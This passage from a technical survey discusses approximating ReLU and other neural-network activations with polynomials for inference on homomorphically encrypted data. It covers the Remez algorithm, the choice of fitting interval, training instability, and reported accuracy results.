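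The Chebyshev fit has the largest worst-case error here because its weight is smallest in the middle of the interval, where ReLU has its kink. Kern and colleagues found that at higher degrees, too, good minimax polynomials were roughly twice as precise as Chebyshev ones. Minimax is the usual choice for encrypted inference because the server cannot see the inputs, and a bound on the worst-case error covers every input inside the interval, though it guarantees nothing outside.

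### The Remez algorithm

*On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks* (Ali, So and Avestimehr, 2020) applies Chebyshev's test for a minimax polynomial to ReLU. A polynomial of degree at most $n$ has the smallest possible maximum error exactly when its error reaches its largest size at $n + 2$ or more points, with alternating signs. If another such polynomial had a smaller maximum error, the difference between the two would change sign between each pair of neighboring points. The difference would then have at least $n + 1$ zeros, which is too many for a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $n$.

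The *Remez algorithm* searches for such a polynomial by improving a set of trial points:

1. Choose $n + 2$ trial points $x_0, \dots, x_{n+1}$ in the interval.
2. Solve the linear equations $p(x_i) - f(x_i) = (-1)^i E$ for the $n + 1$ coefficients of $p$ and the common error $E$.
3. Find the points where the error of this $p$ is actually largest, and make them the new trial points, keeping the signs alternating.
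4. Repeat until the largest error is no bigger than $E$, up to a small tolerance.

For a quadratic fit to ReLU on $[-1, 1]$, the work is short enough to do by hand. ReLU equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, and $x/2$ is already a polynomial, so only $|x|/2$ needs fitting, with some $cx^2 + d$. Both are symmetric around zero, so three trial points from 0 to 1 are enough. Suppose they are 0, 0.8 and 1. The equations are

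$$d = E, \qquad 0.64c + d - 0.4 = -E, \qquad c + d - 0.5 = E,$$

and they give $c = 0.5$ and $d = E = 0.04$.

| Round | Trial points | Fitted polynomial | $E$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.8, 1 | $x^2/2 + x/2 + 0.04$ | 0.04 | 0.085, at 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | $x^2/2 + x/2 + 0.0625$ | 0.0625 | 0.0625, at 0, 0.5 and 1 |

In the first round, the polynomial is too low at 0.5, so that point replaces 0.8. In the second round, the largest error equals $E$ and the algorithm stops. Each round also gives lower and upper bounds on the smallest achievable error, which are 0.04 and 0.085 in the first round.

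With the mirror images at −0.5 and −1, the error reaches its maximum at five points. Four such points are enough to show that a quadratic is optimal, and five are enough for a cubic, so no cubic has a smaller worst-case error on this interval. The same holds at every higher odd degree. For example, on an interval centered on zero, the best degree-15 polynomial for ReLU is no more accurate than the best degree-14 one.

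### A wider interval flattens the curve

ReLU makes it easy to move this result to another interval, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If $p_1$ is the best quadratic on $[-1, 1]$, then $r\,p_1(x/r)$ is the best one on $[-r, r]$:

$$p_r(x) = \frac{x^2}{2r} + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{r}{16}, \qquad \text{with worst error } \frac{r}{16}.$$

Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026), in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, prove the general rule that ReLU's minimax error at any fixed degree grows in proportion to $r$. The slope, $x/r + 1/2$, shows what happens to the shape:

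| $r$ | Worst error | Slope at $x = -1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 6.25 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| ReLU itself | – | 0 | 1 |

A low-degree polynomial fitted to ReLU on a wide interval is nearly the straight line $x/2$ plus a constant for inputs of ordinary size, so the network loses most of the benefit of having several layers.

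An activation of this kind appears in Takabi, Podschwadt and colleagues (2019), *Privacy preserving Neural Network Inference on Encrypted Data with GPUs*. Their network decides whether an overhead photograph contains a car, and six of its activations are

$$0.00046984x^2 + 0.5x.$$

At $x = 10$ this gives 5.05 instead of 10, and at $x = -10$ it gives −4.95 instead of 0. The squared term becomes as large as the linear one only when $x$ reaches 1,064. Takabi and colleagues do not state the interval, but the minimax formula would give this coefficient of $x^2$ when $r$ is about 1,064.

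The network still reached 97.94% accuracy when trained with this polynomial, compared with 99.71% for ReLU. These figures do not show how much the tiny squared term contributed, because there is no linear network to compare against. The task has only two classes, so a mostly linear classifier may do well on it. Training can also enlarge the weights until the activations receive inputs in the hundreds, where the polynomial is noticeably curved.

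Wide intervals also flatten polynomial fits to the sigmoid. In *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning as a Service*, Hesamifard, Takabi and colleagues (2018) fitted the sigmoid on intervals from $[-10, 10]$ to $[-10{,}000, 10{,}000]$ and found that accuracy and coefficient size both fell as the interval widened. On $[-1{,}000, 1{,}000]$, some coefficients were around $10^{-30}$. A CKKS scale of $2^{45}$ rounds anything below about $10^{-14}$ to zero, so a server would have to shrink the inputs to $[-1, 1]$ first and use Chebyshev polynomials, whose coefficients stay large enough to encode.

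Hesamifard and colleagues also based the interval on the data. They averaged each feature of a dataset and tried intervals based on the largest, smallest and mean of those averages. The mean worked best. On 17 datasets, networks with a polynomial of degree 2 or 3 in one layer did at least as well as networks with the sigmoid. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they selected a suitable polynomial for each dataset from 1,920 candidates, while the sigmoid was fixed. The averages also come from the raw data, whose values can differ greatly from the weighted sums that reach an activation.

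### Every quadratic is a shifted square

The quadratic fit to ReLU can be rewritten as

$$\frac{x^2}{2r} + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{r}{16} = \frac{1}{2r}\left(x + \frac{r}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{r}{16}.$$

The layer before the activation can add $r/2$ to its biases, and the layer after it can absorb the factor $1/(2r)$ and the final $-r/16$. Apart from small effects at the edges of images, a network with this activation can therefore compute only what a network of plain squares can. The choice of quadratic matters a great deal when it replaces ReLU in a network already trained with ReLU. If the network is trained with the quadratic from the start, the choice mainly affects how well training goes.

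That effect can still be large. Ali and colleagues dropped the constant from the fit on $[-1, 1]$ and doubled the rest, which gives $x^2 + x$. They compared it with the square and ReLU on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The networks ran without encryption:

| Network | Data | ReLU | $x^2 + x$ | $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 activation layers | CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 83.0% | 77.4% |
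| 7 activation layers | CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| 9 activation layers | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 81.0% |
| 9 activation layers | CIFAR-100 | 64.2% | 55.4% | 46.0% |

The linear term adds 4 to 9 percentage points, probably because the slope of $x^2 + x$ is close to 1 for small inputs, while that of $x^2$ is close to 0, so small values pass on almost no training signal. In the seven-layer network, the ReLU version also kept max pooling while the others used sums, so the ReLU column does not isolate the effect of the activation.

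The reason for doubling ReLU comes from integer arithmetic, which BFV also uses. If a polynomial $p$ has integer coefficients, then $p(1) - p(-1)$ is always even, because the even-power terms cancel and the odd-power terms double. For ReLU this difference is 1, so such a polynomial must be off by at least 0.5 at one end of $[-1, 1]$, whatever its degree. Doubling ReLU makes the difference 2, and Ali and colleagues show that polynomials with integer coefficients can approximate $2 \times \text{ReLU}$ to any accuracy on this interval.

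Chou and colleagues restricted the coefficients to powers of two to speed up multiplication in their encoding. Rounding each minimax coefficient separately can give a poor fit, so they searched the allowed polynomials for the one with the smallest worst-case error. For a quadratic fit to ReLU, the restriction has no effect when $r$ is a power of two, because $1/(2r)$, $1/2$ and $r/16$ are then also powers of two. For $r = 3$, the best allowed polynomial is the one for $r = 4$, and the worst-case error rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

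### Why the kink slows convergence

Raising the degree reduces the error at very different rates for different functions. Kern and colleagues use two standard bounds for Chebyshev approximations $\pi_n$ of degree $n$ on $[-1, 1]$. For a function with a limited number of derivatives,

$$|f(x) - \pi_n(x)| \le \frac{4V}{\pi\nu(n-\nu)^\nu}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the order of the first derivative that jumps, and $V$ is that derivative's total variation. ReLU's first derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so $\nu = V = 1$ and the bound is $4/(\pi(n-1))$. Halving the error takes about twice the degree.

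The smallest possible error for a degree-$n$ polynomial approximating ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ is close to $0.14/n$ for large $n$. The error shrinks this slowly because the polynomial's slope has to change from about 0 to about 1 near zero. If its values stay moderate, it needs a width of about $1/n$ to make that change, and rounding off the corner over that width leaves an error of about the same order. On $[-r, r]$ the smallest error is close to $0.14r/n$, so an error of 0.01 takes a degree of about 14 on $[-1, 1]$, 140 on $[-10, 10]$ and 700 on $[-50, 50]$. Degree 700 would use about ten levels for every activation layer. Composing lower-degree polynomials can reach such high degrees with far fewer multiplications.

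The sigmoid has no kink, and neither do two smooth relatives of ReLU. SiLU is $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$. GELU, common in language models, is $x$ times the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. All three are *analytic*, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. For such functions the bound is

$$|f(x) - \pi_n(x)| \le \frac{4M\rho^{-n}}{\rho - 1},$$

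so each additional degree divides the bound by $\rho$. The size of $\rho$ depends on how far the function extends into the complex numbers without breaking down. The formula considers ellipses around the interval, with $\rho$ as the sum of their two half-axes and $M$ as the function's largest size inside. The sigmoid and SiLU break down at $\pm\pi i$, where $1 + e^{-x}$ is zero. After shrinking $[-r, r]$ to $[-1, 1]$, those points lie at $\pm\pi i/r$, so $\rho$ can approach

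$$\frac{\pi}{r} + \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi^2}{r^2}}.$$

| Interval | Limit of $\rho$ | Extra degrees for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | 6.44 | about 1.2 |
| $[-10, 10]$ | 1.36 | about 7.4 |
| $[-100, 100]$ | 1.03 | about 73 |

GELU has no singularities in the complex plane, so $\rho$ can be arbitrarily large, although $M$ grows with it. In tests by Kern and colleagues on $[-1, 1]$, the error for GELU fell even faster than the errors for the sigmoid and SiLU.

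The advantage of smooth functions shrinks on wide intervals. GELU bends from flat to sloping over a few units around zero, which looks almost like a kink to a low-degree polynomial that has to cover $[-20, 20]$. Woo and colleagues measured this for degree 15, modeling the inputs as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. They compared the fit on $[-20, 20]$ with the fit on the interval that gave the smallest average error. The table gives the square roots of their mean squared errors:

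| Function | Error on $[-20, 20]$ | Best interval | Error on best interval | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.13 | $[-3.2, 3.2]$ | 0.024 | 5-fold |
| GELU | 0.13 | $[-4.6, 4.6]$ | 0.00059 | 210-fold |
| Tanh | 0.14 | $[-3.0, 3.0]$ | 0.00023 | 630-fold |
| Sigmoid | 0.021 | $[-4.5, 4.5]$ | 0.000011 | 2,000-fold |

Tanh is a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1. GELU is no easier to fit than ReLU on the wide interval. The figures for the best intervals assume perfect clipping, which moves every input outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. An encrypted computation can only approximate this step.

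### ReLU and GELU in whole networks

Kern and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same layers, one with ReLU and one with GELU, and replaced the activations with minimax polynomials. For each network they computed a guaranteed limit on how far any output could move, for any permitted input. The accuracies are for the original network and the polynomial version, both without encryption:

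| Network | Degree | Error limit, ReLU | Error limit, GELU | Accuracy, ReLU | Accuracy, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 27 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 | 73.31% → 73.24% | 72.25% → 72.25% |
| Digits, four layers | 119 | 2.93 | 0.00031 | 98.64% → 98.64% | 98.93% → 98.93% |
| Digits, six layers | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 | 99.12% → 99.09% | 98.94% → 98.93% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 119 | 102 | 27 | 67.24% → 66.18% | 69.56% → 68.70% |
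| CIFAR-10, smaller | 247 | 49 | 0.93 | 67.24% → 67.57% | 69.56% → 69.50% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 119 | 232 | 86 | 76.30% → 72.35% | 77.28% → 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 247 | 111 | 19 | 76.30% → 76.31% | 77.28% → 75.13% |

GELU has the smaller limit in every row, by a factor of almost 10,000 for the four-layer digit network but only about 3 for the larger CIFAR-10 network at degree 119. GELU's advantage is greater for the digit network than for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, and Kern and colleagues attribute this to the digit network's narrower intervals.

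However, a smaller limit does not guarantee better accuracy. In the larger CIFAR-10 network at degree 119, GELU lost 12 percentage points of accuracy and ReLU lost 4. GELU still lost 2 points at degree 247. The limits describe the worst possible input, while accuracy depends on typical images and on how close their top two scores are. The four-layer digit network with ReLU kept its accuracy even though its limit was 2.93.

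The error depends strongly on the interval, so fitting each unit's polynomial to that unit's own range also helps. Kern and colleagues found that, at high degrees, this made the error in the aircraft network at least 4.7 times smaller than with one polynomial per layer. In the four-layer digit network with guaranteed ranges, the error was at least 18 times smaller at degree 100.

### CryptoDL and the derivative of ReLU

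*CryptoDL* fits ReLU's derivative instead of ReLU itself. Gradient descent uses the derivative to update the weights, so a polynomial with the wrong slope could produce bad updates even if its values are close to ReLU's. ReLU's derivative is a step from 0 to 1, which is hard to approximate with a polynomial, so *CryptoDL* replaces it with the sigmoid, which is smooth. It then fits a polynomial to the sigmoid and integrates that polynomial to get the activation.

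The paper compares this method with four others by training a small digit classifier with each polynomial:

| Method | Degree | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor series | 2 | 40.28% |
| Fit to sampled points of ReLU | 2 | 56.87% |
| Chebyshev | 2 | 68.98% |
| Chebyshev with a modified weight | 2 | 88.53% |
| Integrated fit to the sigmoid | 3 | 98.52% |

The modified weight is almost zero at the center of the interval, where the kink is. CryptoDL's own method has the best result, but it is also the only one that uses a degree-3 polynomial, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the degree.

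Degree 2 alone can't explain the low scores either, since CryptoNets reached 98.95% accuracy in a similar network with x² as the activation. On the same interval centered on zero, least squares and Chebyshev approximation give quadratics of nearly the same shape, with leading coefficients that differ by only about 10%. Accuracy differences of tens of percentage points more likely come from the interval, the constant term or unstable training than from the error measure each method minimizes.

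The degree of CryptoDL's polynomial is itself a little puzzling. Ali and colleagues describe it as the integral of a quadratic fit to the sigmoid. The sigmoid minus 1/2 is antisymmetric around zero, so on a centered interval with symmetric weights, the squared term of that fit vanishes and leaves a straight line. Integrating a line gives a quadratic, so a cubic term requires an off-center interval or uneven weights. With equal weights and a large $r$, the line has a slope of about $3/(4r)$, and the integral is

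$$\frac{3x^2}{8r} + \frac{x}{2}.$$

This has the same form as the polynomial that Takabi and colleagues made for car photographs using CryptoDL's method, and the two would match if $r$ were about 800. The method can thus also produce a quadratic very similar to a direct fit to ReLU.

CryptoDL's headline accuracy of 99.52% comes from a larger digit network, which scored 99.56% with ReLU, but the encrypted timings come from a small network with 98.52% accuracy. A comparison table in the paper lists the 99.52% alongside the small network's running time of 320 seconds and a throughput of 163,840 predictions an hour. The running time and throughput are also inconsistent. At 8,192 images per batch, 320 seconds per batch gives only 92,160 predictions an hour, while 163,840 would require a batch every 180 seconds. The times for the individual layers add up to 149 seconds.

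On CIFAR-10, CryptoDL reports 91.5% accuracy with polynomial activations and 94.2% with the original activations, both on unencrypted images. It also reports a running time of 11,686 seconds for an encrypted batch, but no accuracy on encrypted images.

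## Training networks that use polynomial activations

Replacing each ReLU in a trained network with a low-degree polynomial, without retraining, usually fails in deep networks because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Training with the polynomials from the start, as CryptoNets did, lets the weights adapt, but the values and gradients can then grow out of control.

### Swapping polynomials into a trained network

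The minimax quadratic for ReLU on $[-10, 10]$ is $x^2/20 + x/2 + 0.625$. If each layer applies only the activation, ReLU leaves an input of 10 unchanged at any depth, but the quadratic turns it into 10.6 after one layer, 21 after five, 298 after eight and more than a million after ten. The polynomial is slightly too high at 10, so the second layer receives a value just outside the interval. Any input above 8.54 eventually grows in the same way. Smaller positive inputs all converge to 1.46, which erases the differences between them.

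Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021), in *Sisyphus*, found this kind of growth in real networks and named it the *escaping activation* problem. They trained networks with ReLU, then replaced every ReLU with a least-squares polynomial and kept the weights. For each network, an automated search chose a degree from 2 to 9 and a fitting interval between $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and $[-50, 50]$. Accuracy fell only from 99.32% to 99.14% in LeNet, a five-layer digit classifier, but from 92.78% to 13.31% on CIFAR-10 in VGG16, a 16-layer image network. The polynomial VGG16 correctly classified 87.57% of the images that caused no overflow, which implies that about 85% of all images caused one.

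Depth alone does not predict the failures. ResNet-32 has twice as many layers as VGG16, yet it reached 90.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with polynomial activations, compared with 91.72% with ReLU. Garimella and colleagues do not explain this exception. Since the search could choose a degree as high as 9, the result does not show that a quadratic would work for this network.

### Why training is unstable

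Take a chain of squaring layers with all weights equal to 1. After $n$ layers, an input $x$ has become $x^{2^n}$, and the gradient with respect to that input is $2^n x^{2^n - 1}$. The table follows inputs of 0.8 and 1.2:

| Squarings | Value from 0.8 | Gradient | Value from 1.2 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 6.91 |
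| 3 | 0.168 | 1.68 | 4.30 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.56 | 18.5 | 247 |
| 5 | 0.00079 | 0.032 | 342 | 9,115 |
| 6 | 0.00000063 | 0.00005 | 116,842 | 6.2 million |

With ReLU, both inputs would keep their values and have a gradient of 1. With squaring, one gradient explodes, while the other vanishes and leaves the early layers almost unchanged. Smaller weights can limit the growth of the larger input, but they make the smaller one vanish even sooner. Squaring also squares the ratio between the two values, which grows from 1.5 to about 186 billion after six layers, and no fixed weight can reverse that growth. The linear term in the $x^2 + x$ activation of Ali and colleagues helps with small values but does not stop large ones from growing.

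### Batch normalization before the activation

Batch normalization can keep most inputs to the polynomial small. It replaces each input $x$ with

$$\gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training images, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If a unit receives 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 for five images, their squares run from 3,600 to 19,600. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, normalization first turns the inputs into −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, whose squares run from 0 to 2. After training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed, so the step can still merge into the preceding weighted sum.

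In *Privacy-Preserving Classification on Deep Neural Network*, Chabanne, de Wargny and colleagues (2017) combined batch normalization with the CryptoNets approach. Their network had six nonlinear layers, compared with two in CryptoNets. They reported that its accuracy on MNIST rivaled that of the best unencrypted networks, but their abstract doesn't include a figure or specify whether the test images were encrypted. In a patent, Chabanne, Milgram and colleagues place the normalization before each polynomial activation. According to Garimella and colleagues, the 2017 work used polynomials of degree 2, 4 and 6 and tested them only on MNIST.

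Normalization controls the typical size of the inputs but not the extremes. A value five standard deviations from the mean still becomes 25 when squared, and later layers can enlarge it further. A new image can also produce values that the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ do not fit.

### Imitating a ReLU network layer by layer

Replacing ReLUs gradually avoids disturbing the whole network at once. A designer can blend the two activations as $(1-t)\,\text{ReLU}(x) + t\,p(x)$ and raise $t$ from 0 to 1 during training, or replace a few layers at a time. *AESPA* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes results from the second approach in Delphi, a system in which the client helps to compute the activations. In a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-100, replacing 26 of the 31 ReLUs with quadratics reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but accuracy fell quickly after that. Delphi can keep the remaining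 five ReLUs because the client takes part, whereas a server that works alone on encrypted data has to replace all 31.

Garimella and colleagues combined gradual replacement with *distillation*, which trains one network to imitate another. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network with ReLU.
2. Copy its first layer, replace ReLU with the square, and train the copy to match the original layer's outputs.
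3. Freeze that layer, add a copy of the next one, and repeat until the network is complete.
4. Unfreeze the layers gradually and train on the correct labels.

During the imitation stage, gradients pass through only one square activation at a time. This was enough for AlexNet and the 11-layer VGG11. In most of the deeper networks, small mismatches in the early layers grew until training diverged.

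Garimella and colleagues then rescaled the inputs to each square activation using the inputs' minimum and maximum, and training became stable in every network. But finding the maximum of encrypted values is as hard as computing ReLU, so to classify new images they used averages of the minimum and maximum stored during training, and the values diverged again. When they used the true minimum and maximum in ResNet-18, the values stayed close to those of the ReLU network.

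| Network | Data | ReLU | Polynomial swapped in | Layer-by-layer imitation | Imitation with stored minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.32% | 99.14% | 99.45% | 99.26% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 85.47% | 1.28% | 79.94% | 79.32% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 90.46% | 8.49% | 82.19% | 82.85% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.78% | 13.31% | diverged | 82.25% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.21% | 13.64% | diverged | 83.61% |
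| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 91.72% | 90.48% | diverged | 56.93% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.39% | 1.00% | diverged | 65.17% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100 | 67.83% | 66.31% | diverged | 19.86% |

All these accuracies are for unencrypted images. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) describes another method that trained quadratic networks but failed on ResNets deeper than ResNet-18 because of exploding gradients.

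### Normalizing each term separately

Park and colleagues reported much better results with quadratics. They built their activation from *Hermite polynomials*, which suit inputs that follow a normal distribution. The first three are

$$h_0 = 1, \qquad h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x^2 - 1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The closest combination to ReLU, on average over inputs from a standard normal distribution, is

$$0.399\,h_0 + 0.5\,h_1 + 0.282\,h_2 \approx 0.199x^2 + 0.5x + 0.199.$$

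This is also an ordinary quadratic, and its values could escape like those of the others. Park and colleagues changed the normalization by applying it to each Hermite term before adding the terms. If the inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, $h_1$ has a standard deviation of 10 but $h_2$ has one of 100, so the squared term dominates. Normalizing both terms to a standard deviation of 1 restores the intended balance of 0.5 to 0.282 in every layer. After training, the means and standard deviations are fixed, and the activation becomes a single quadratic for each channel.

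They tested this on ResNets, on *pre-activation* ResNets, which apply the activation before each convolution instead of after it, and on VGG16. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 categories. Each entry gives the accuracy with ReLU, then with the quadratic:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.95% → 92.38% | 73.45% → 71.99% | 60.80% → 58.84% |
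| ResNet-18 | 95.57% → 94.96% | 77.93% → 77.40% | 63.72% → 63.35% |
| ResNet-32 | 93.85% → 93.83% | 71.66% → 63.98% | 55.06% → 43.04% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-32 | 93.21% → 91.79% | 70.21% → 67.85% | 55.58% → 53.09% |

ResNet-18 loses 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.6 in Garimella and colleagues' experiments. ResNet-32 does poorly on the two harder datasets. Park and colleagues attribute this to its layout, which places a ReLU after each shortcut, where their combined normalization and activation cannot replace it directly. They had to rearrange this network, but not the pre-activation version.

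They also trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with the same quadratic and ordinary batch normalization, which was not enough at this depth. With normalization before the activation, as in Chabanne and colleagues' patent, the training loss fluctuated and did not approach zero. With normalization after it, the network fitted its training images well but did worse on test images than the version with separate normalization.

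These accuracies were also measured on unencrypted images. Park and colleagues ran their networks in Delphi, where the quadratic activations cut the waiting time by a factor of 17 to 61. Delphi uses homomorphic encryption for one weighted sum at a time and involves the client in every activation, so the experiments do not test a long encrypted computation.

### Penalizing large inputs

Baruch, Drucker and colleagues (2023), in *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption*, reduced the range of inputs that each polynomial has to cover. The inputs to an activation in a trained network can span several hundred, which makes a low-degree fit inaccurate. Their training loss therefore includes a penalty:

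$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + w\,\lVert (m_1, \dots, m_L) \rVert_q.$$

Here $m_i$ is usually the largest absolute input to activation layer $i$, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $q = 1$, the penalty is $w$ times the sum of the maxima, so three layers with maxima of 40, 12 and 8 give a penalty of $60w$, or 0.06 for $w = 0.001$.

The procedure starts from a trained network:

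1. Replace max pooling with mean pooling and continue training with the penalty until the ranges are small.
2. Measure the range of each activation's inputs on a separate set of images.
3. Fit a polynomial to each layer's range and replace the original activation.
4. Train again, with a penalty about 100 times stronger.

The ranges shrank to about $[-10, 10]$, and Baruch and colleagues used polynomials of degree 18. By the earlier estimate of $0.14r/n$, the worst-case error for ReLU would be about 0.08, compared with 0.8 on $[-100, 100]$. The benefit presumably comes from bringing the largest inputs closer to the typical ones, since shrinking every value in a ReLU network by the same factor would leave the error just as large relative to the values.

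Their tests included ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network that uses GELU:

| Network | Data | Degree | Original network | Polynomial network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 18 | 55.00% | 54.60% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 | 80.86% | 76.20% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 18 | 81.88% | 77.00% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 18 | 82.10% | 79.09% |
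| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 18 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.84% | 97.03% |

The ResNet-152 accuracies are unusually high for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet results are better evidence. They show that polynomial networks can be very deep with a loss of 3 to 5 percentage points in accuracy, but not that quadratic activations work at that depth. Baruch and colleagues timed an encrypted ResNet-50 with quadratic activations but reported no accuracy for it. ConvNeXt-Tiny could use degree-4 polynomials on CIFAR-10 partly because GELU is smoother than ReLU, and partly because the network has one activation per block, while ResNet-50 has three.

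Baruch and colleagues ran the large networks on encrypted images, using bootstrapping. On a graphics card, ResNet-18 took 7 minutes, ResNet-50 took 31 and ResNet-152 took 76. But the accuracies in the table almost certainly come from unencrypted images, because running ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at 31 minutes each would occupy one graphics card for almost three years.

The polynomial versions may also transfer less well to new tasks. Baruch and colleagues converted the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, and retrained it on ImageNet because they lacked the original training data. Without training on the new tasks, its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 73.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 73.9% on a collection of pet photographs. The change of training data may explain part of the loss.

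### Learning the coefficients

Gradient descent can adjust a polynomial's coefficients along with the network's weights. In *AutoPoly-HE*, Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues (2026) start each activation as $p(x) = x$ and train the network with each degree from 2 to 6. For ResNets, they choose the degree with the best accuracy after subtracting 0.5 percentage points per level and 0.05 for each degree above 1. A degree-4 activation therefore has to beat a quadratic's accuracy by more than 0.6 points. This formula counts about $\log_2 d$ levels for degree $d$, although they evaluate the polynomials with Horner's rule, which takes $d$ levels.

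For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method chose

$$0.2339x^2 + 1.1185x - 0.0533$$

and reached 85.93% accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it chose a cubic and reached 57.48%. Elkhatib and colleagues give no ReLU baseline. In Park and colleagues' experiments, which used a different training setup, ResNet-18 with ReLU reached 95.57% and 77.93%. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that learning the coefficients is enough to match ReLU.

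Before applying the polynomial, the activation also clips each input to $[-T, T]$, where $T$ is set during training. This keeps values from escaping that range, but an encrypted computation can only approximate the clipping. If the server omitted it, large inputs could escape again.

Elkhatib and colleagues report encrypted running times, but these cannot cover a whole ResNet, because ResNet-18 has 17 activations in a row, their CKKS settings provide only two or three levels, and they mention no bootstrapping. They also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One of these, ViT-B/16, reached 94.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.09% on CIFAR-100. The transformer runs on unencrypted data, and only its summary of the image is encrypted for the final classification step.

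### Preserving the predicted class

Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*, returned to replacing ReLU with a polynomial in a trained network without retraining. Their quadratic only has to preserve the class the network predicts, not resemble ReLU. The method applies to networks with one activation layer.

Suppose such a network has hidden values $y_j$ and output weights $a_j$, and the sign of its score decides between two classes. If every ReLU becomes $\alpha u^2 + \beta u + \eta$, the new score is

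$$\alpha \sum_j a_j y_j^2 + \beta \sum_j a_j y_j + \text{constant}.$$

The two sums do not depend on the coefficients, so each input becomes a point in a plane. A quadratic can preserve all the decisions if and only if a straight line separates the two classes of points.

For example, take a network with two hidden units whose output weights are both 1. It assigns an input to the positive class when the ReLU outputs add up to more than 2:

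| Hidden values | Sum of ReLU outputs | Class | Sum of $u$ | Sum of $u^2$ | Sum of $u^2 + 2u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −3 | 3 | Positive | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | Positive | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −3, −3 | 0 | Negative | −6 | 18 | 6 |

No threshold on the sum of $u$ or the sum of $u^2$ separates the classes. Any threshold between 6 and 16 on the sum of $u^2 + 2u$ separates them, even though this activation gives 15 at $u = 3$, where ReLU gives 3.

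With more than two classes, each requirement that the predicted class outscore another is a linear inequality in the three coefficients. Often no coefficients satisfy all the inequalities, so the method searches for ones that keep the violations small. In the main experiments, an exact solution existed only for a small breast cancer dataset, and it guarantees the predicted class only for the examples used to choose the coefficients.

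The table compares the result with a plain square and with a degree-7 minimax polynomial, all without retraining and on unencrypted data. Otto is a product classification task. For the aircraft photographs and the MASSIVE text commands, an existing model first turns each input into a list of features:

| Task | ReLU | Square | Degree-7 minimax | Decision-aware quadratic | Same prediction as ReLU |
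|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.83% | 73.30% | 89.73% | 89.95% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.14% | 35.84% | 49.68% | 52.64% | 87.41% |
| Otto | 79.71% | 38.53% | 71.87% | 76.05% | 87.05% |
| Aircraft | 79.40% | 25.50% | 78.75% | 78.25% | 94.55% |
| MASSIVE | 85.56% | 52.40% | 85.49% | 85.45% | 98.69% |

The plain square does badly even with a single activation layer, while the fitted quadratic usually comes close to ReLU in accuracy. Networks with similar accuracy can still classify many images differently. On CIFAR-10, the quadratic is slightly more accurate than ReLU, but their predictions differ on about one image in eight.

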